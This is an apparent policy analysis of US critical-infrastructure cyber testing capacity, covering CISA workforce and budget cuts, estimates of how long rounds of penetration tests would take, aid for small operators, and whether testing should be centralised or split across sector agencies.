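CISA's workforce fell from 3,395 employees in September 2024 to 2,285 in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Most of the recorded fall came after September 2025, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* says about 1,000 people left in the first months of 2025. People who accept a buyout can stay on the payroll for months, which probably explains the difference.

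In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $2.49 billion for CISA in the fiscal year that began in October. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security* describes this as a cut of $707 million. AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, puts the reduction at about $385 million after transfers, which matches the Congressional Research Service's comparison with the 2025 budget. The request is only $118 million below the budget Congress approved for 2026.

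The proposal would also cut 867 funded positions, leaving 2,865. Because so many posts were already empty, CISA would still have room for about 580 more people than it employed in March. That explains how Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin could defend the budget in June while saying that CISA probably needed around 600 more employees.

The Office of Management and Budget accuses CISA of censorship, poor management and self-promotion, and says the budget returns it to defending federal networks and infrastructure. Mullin and Edgar (2026) told Congress in *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that the cuts fall on redundant functions and programmes that no law requires. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators he doesn't necessarily believe "more money means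 more security". He promised to identify gaps first and then ask for money if necessary.

The proposed budget would cut penetration tests of infrastructure, which are hard to describe as a distraction from CISA's core mission. Some of the other proposed cuts, such as those to school safety programmes, have little to do with testing power stations. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

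Members of both parties have criticised cuts to CISA. Republican representative Don Bacon, who chairs a House cyber subcommittee, wants Congress to expand the agency instead, MeriTalk reports. Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin says the budget would cut the programme through which CISA briefed states about a threat to water systems in July. Axios reports that CISA did not replace its chief AI officer when she left and was not among the agencies that first received Claude Mythos.

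CISA's headcount doesn't show how many testers left. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office to find out which capabilities the agency lost (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

CISA is hiring again. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance, and the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). On 25 November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). At a hearing on 19 November, senators heard that the agency was nearly 1,000 people short of its January 2025 level. If that figure was current, another 400 recruits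 would close less than half the gap, even if nobody else left.

The US Tech Force, which recruits technical staff for federal agencies, had 10 employees in June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By late November it had hired nearly 500 engineers. They are modernising and securing government systems across major agencies, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, so few may be available to test a private water company.

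The bodies that test AI models are much smaller than CISA. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists for a year, with nothing left for computing.

### How long one round of tests would take

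The time needed to test every operator once is simple to calculate:

Years per round = number of operators ÷ tests per year

The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities. If an agency fully assessed 50 a year, a hypothetical figure, it would need 60 years to cover them all. CISA's budget request gives a better idea of the number of tests, at least for ordinary penetration tests, which are less demanding than its red team's long covert attacks.

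Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would take $19.3 million from the programme and cut testing by about 60%, or "potentially 240 fewer" tests. CISA must therefore be running about 400 tests a year (240 ÷ 0.6), and the cut would leave about 160. The table shows how long a round would take if every test went to a single group of operators. The operator counts are rounded from Energy Information Administration, American Hospital Association and EPA figures.

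| Operators | Number | Years at 400 tests a year | Years at 160 tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 3,000 | 7.5 | 19 |
| Hospitals | 6,100 | 15 | 38 |
| Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | 10,000 | 25 | 63 |
| All community water systems | 50,000 | 125 | 313 |

Covering electricity, hospitals and all community water systems would take 148 years at the current rate and 369 years after the cut. The earliest results would be out of date long before the last operator was tested.

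The same budget figures imply that each test costs about $80,000 ($19.3 million ÷ 240). Testing the 10,000 larger water systems every three years, as the EU does with important banks, would take about 3,300 tests a year and cost roughly $270 million. That is about a tenth of CISA's requested budget, so the government could afford it. Finding enough testers would be harder, since CISA would need more than eight times its present testing capacity for water alone.

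### Choosing whom to test

With so few tests, an agency has to decide where each one will do the most good. Suppose a test halves an operator's chance of a serious failure over the next year. At a regional power company with a 0.5% chance of a $2 billion failure, the test avoids an expected loss of $5 million. At a small water company with a 5% chance of a $10 million failure, it avoids $250,000. Either test would justify its $80,000 cost, but the power company's avoids 20 times as much expected loss.

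Limited testing capacity is a reason to give full tests to the few operators whose failure would spread furthest. Size is only a rough guide to which operators those are. About 9% of US community water systems serve roughly four-fifths of the population, but that is still some 4,500 systems, as many as CISA tests in 11 years. A better list than one based on size would put a medium-sized water company near the top if a hospital and a power station both depend on it and neither has another supply.

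Making such a list takes analysts who understand how the sectors depend on each other, and the proposed budget would reduce their number. It provides $5 million for a National Risk Register but would cut $18.5 million from the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which builds software to analyse risks that cross sectors. The cut is most of the centre's budget. CISA could end up with a strategy of protecting the most important infrastructure but less ability to identify it.

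Concentrating tests on the operators whose failure would have the largest consequences also leaves small operators untested, and attackers who want easy targets will find them. Automated scanning can reach far more small operators because scanning one more costs very little. A scanner checks an operator's internet-facing systems for exposed controllers, missing patches and other known weaknesses, which are what ARTEX mostly exploits.

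However, a scan from outside would have missed the plain-text passwords that CISA's red team found inside a water utility, and it can't show whether anyone would respond to an alarm. CISA also runs CyberSentry, which places intrusion sensors on participating operators' networks. The budget would cut that programme's funding by 75%, though CISA says better technology lets it spend less.

Governments could also test vendors that many companies share, instead of testing the companies themselves. If 50 small water companies like the one in the example let the same contractor maintain their controllers remotely, and that access is their main weakness, one test of the contractor could avoid up to $12.5 million in expected losses. That is more than the test of the power company would avoid.

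The Energy Department tests industrial components for vulnerabilities through a programme called CyTRICS. The department's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* sets a target of raising the number of systems tested by 10% a year, which would double it in about seven years. The department relies partly on manufacturers and operators to provide equipment, but it can buy high-risk components itself, so a vendor can't avoid a test by declining to take part.

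Vendor tests don't cover what customers do with the product. A controller that was sound when it left the factory may be unsafe at a plant that kept the default password. A fix also helps only the customers who install it.

Shared ranges and testbeds, such as the Energy Department's Mjölnir for AI models, let many organisations use the same expensive equipment. Staff from 100 water companies could train on a typical dosing system at a regional range. However, the range would not reproduce weaknesses specific to one site, such as a forgotten modem at a pumping station, and the companies with the fewest staff would find it hardest to send anyone.

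Choosing some operators at random would also be sensible. Neither volunteers nor the most important operators are typical, so their results don't show how the rest of a sector is doing. If testers broke into 30 of 100 randomly chosen water systems, the share of all water systems they could break into would probably be between about 22% and 40%. No current US figure describes a whole sector nearly that well. However, CISA would need the operators' consent, and refusals would bias the sample.

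### What small operators have been offered

Under Executive Order 14409, CISA should help rural hospitals and community banks as well as local utilities, and that help should include frontier models and other cybersecurity tools. The order also directs CISA to establish or expand services that improve AI-enabled defences, but it came with no new money.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave budget officials 30 days to look for grants that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That description covers a company building a scanner, but officials would have to interpret it generously to include a rural hospital that needs someone to fix what the scanner finds.

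More relevant money exists elsewhere, but not much. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security offered $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments, according to testimony by CISA's Gottumukkala (2026). If the states had spent their whole share on the 10,000 larger water systems, each system would have received about $9,200, far less than the price of one penetration test. The grants also have to cover schools, police forces and everything else local governments run.

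In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, propose that Congress fund a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. The same sum would buy about 6,200 tests at CISA's apparent price. Matching would suit large companies and software vendors better than small utilities, because an operator with no security budget has no money to match.

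Even a free AI tool creates work for the staff who handle its findings. Suppose a rural hospital has two IT staff, who can each spare one day a week, and a model reports 60 problems. If each problem takes half a day to confirm and fix, the hospital needs 15 weeks to deal with one scan. A regional team could run the tool for 20 hospitals, confirm a flaw once in the records software they share, and tell all of them how to fix it. Small operators would probably gain more from such a team than from their own access to a frontier model.

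The proposed budget would remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, but add 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior. It would also stop development of a Critical Infrastructure Shared Services programme and end $45 million of training for partners, whom CISA would refer to other free resources.

Project Armor, the Energy Department's five-year effort to strengthen energy sites, is instead meant to protect energy suppliers to important defence facilities. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the department planned three to seven site assessments, upgrades for at least two operators, and technical help or training for 30 to 40 utilities. At 40 a year, reaching all 3,000 electric utilities would take 75 years. Some beneficiaries may be small, since the department says suppliers to national security sites may lack the resources to address their risks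 alone. A rural cooperative near an air base might qualify, but would not if it were 200 miles away.

The Energy Department also asked for $160 million for the whole office that runs Project Armor, down from $190 million. The office's director described the project at a conference on 18 November, but MeriTalk's account (2026) does not include the number of completed assessments or upgrades. A programme for rural and municipal utilities comes closer to helping small operators generally. Congress gave it $250 million in 2021 for the years 2022 to 2026.

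So far the government has reported more about its own hiring than about what small operators have received. EdexLive's report on the November announcement says Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, also works to expand private companies' access to advanced models. The report doesn't say how many rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities have used one. CISA's July briefings on the threat to water systems are a clearer example of help that was delivered, and they depended more on staff who could travel to the states than on AI.

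### One national body or several

Governments also have to decide where to put the few specialists they can hire. Suppose a country has 48 people who can test frontier models and direct AI agents in an attack. Splitting them among 16 sector agencies would give each agency a team of three. Each team would lose a third of its specialists if one person resigned, and would spend much of its time learning to use each new model, which all 16 teams would have to do separately.

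A single national testing body would avoid the duplication. It could apply one standard to hospitals and power companies and notice when both depend on the same supplier. But an expert at breaking into networks may not know that opening two particular valves together will damage a pump. Sector agencies are more likely to know this, and to know which operators would cooperate.

The United States already divides responsibility between a central agency and sector agencies. CISA is the sector agency for eight of the 16 sectors, and the proposed budget would give the team responsible for them $6.6 million more and add eight positions to help the other sector agencies. The Energy Department has its own laboratories and testbeds. The EPA has no comparable laboratories for testing control systems and little power over water companies, so leaving testing to each sector would make it weakest where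 operators also have the least money.

Recent American experience shows the risk of relying on one body. A source told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director's claims about the 2020 election, not with chemical plants or dams. If CISA had done all the country's testing, a dispute about elections could have weakened protection in every sector at once. Moving the work to the centre of government carries a similar risk. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. In November the White House announced that it would bring its cyber policy teams under two national security councils. This may improve coordination, but it doesn't add staff who can test a plant.

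A large country would probably do better with a central AI laboratory that sector agencies can draw on. With 48 specialists, the laboratory could keep 32 and place one in each of the 16 agencies. The laboratory would test new models, maintain the ranges and develop attack agents. The agencies would choose which operators to test, write realistic scenarios with plant engineers and follow up on repairs.

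This arrangement can fail when work passes between the laboratory and the agencies. The laboratory may favour the agencies with the most influence, sending its experts to the energy sector while the water sector waits. To prevent this, the government could reserve a minimum number of tests for each sector and publish how many each received. The laboratory may also send an agency a technical report that nobody there can use, so each agency needs its own specialist.

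A small country with 30 important operators may do better with a single body. Its testers could visit every operator within a few years and get to know the plants firsthand. Splitting a team of ten among sector agencies would lose more in testing skill than it gained from the agencies' knowledge of their sectors.
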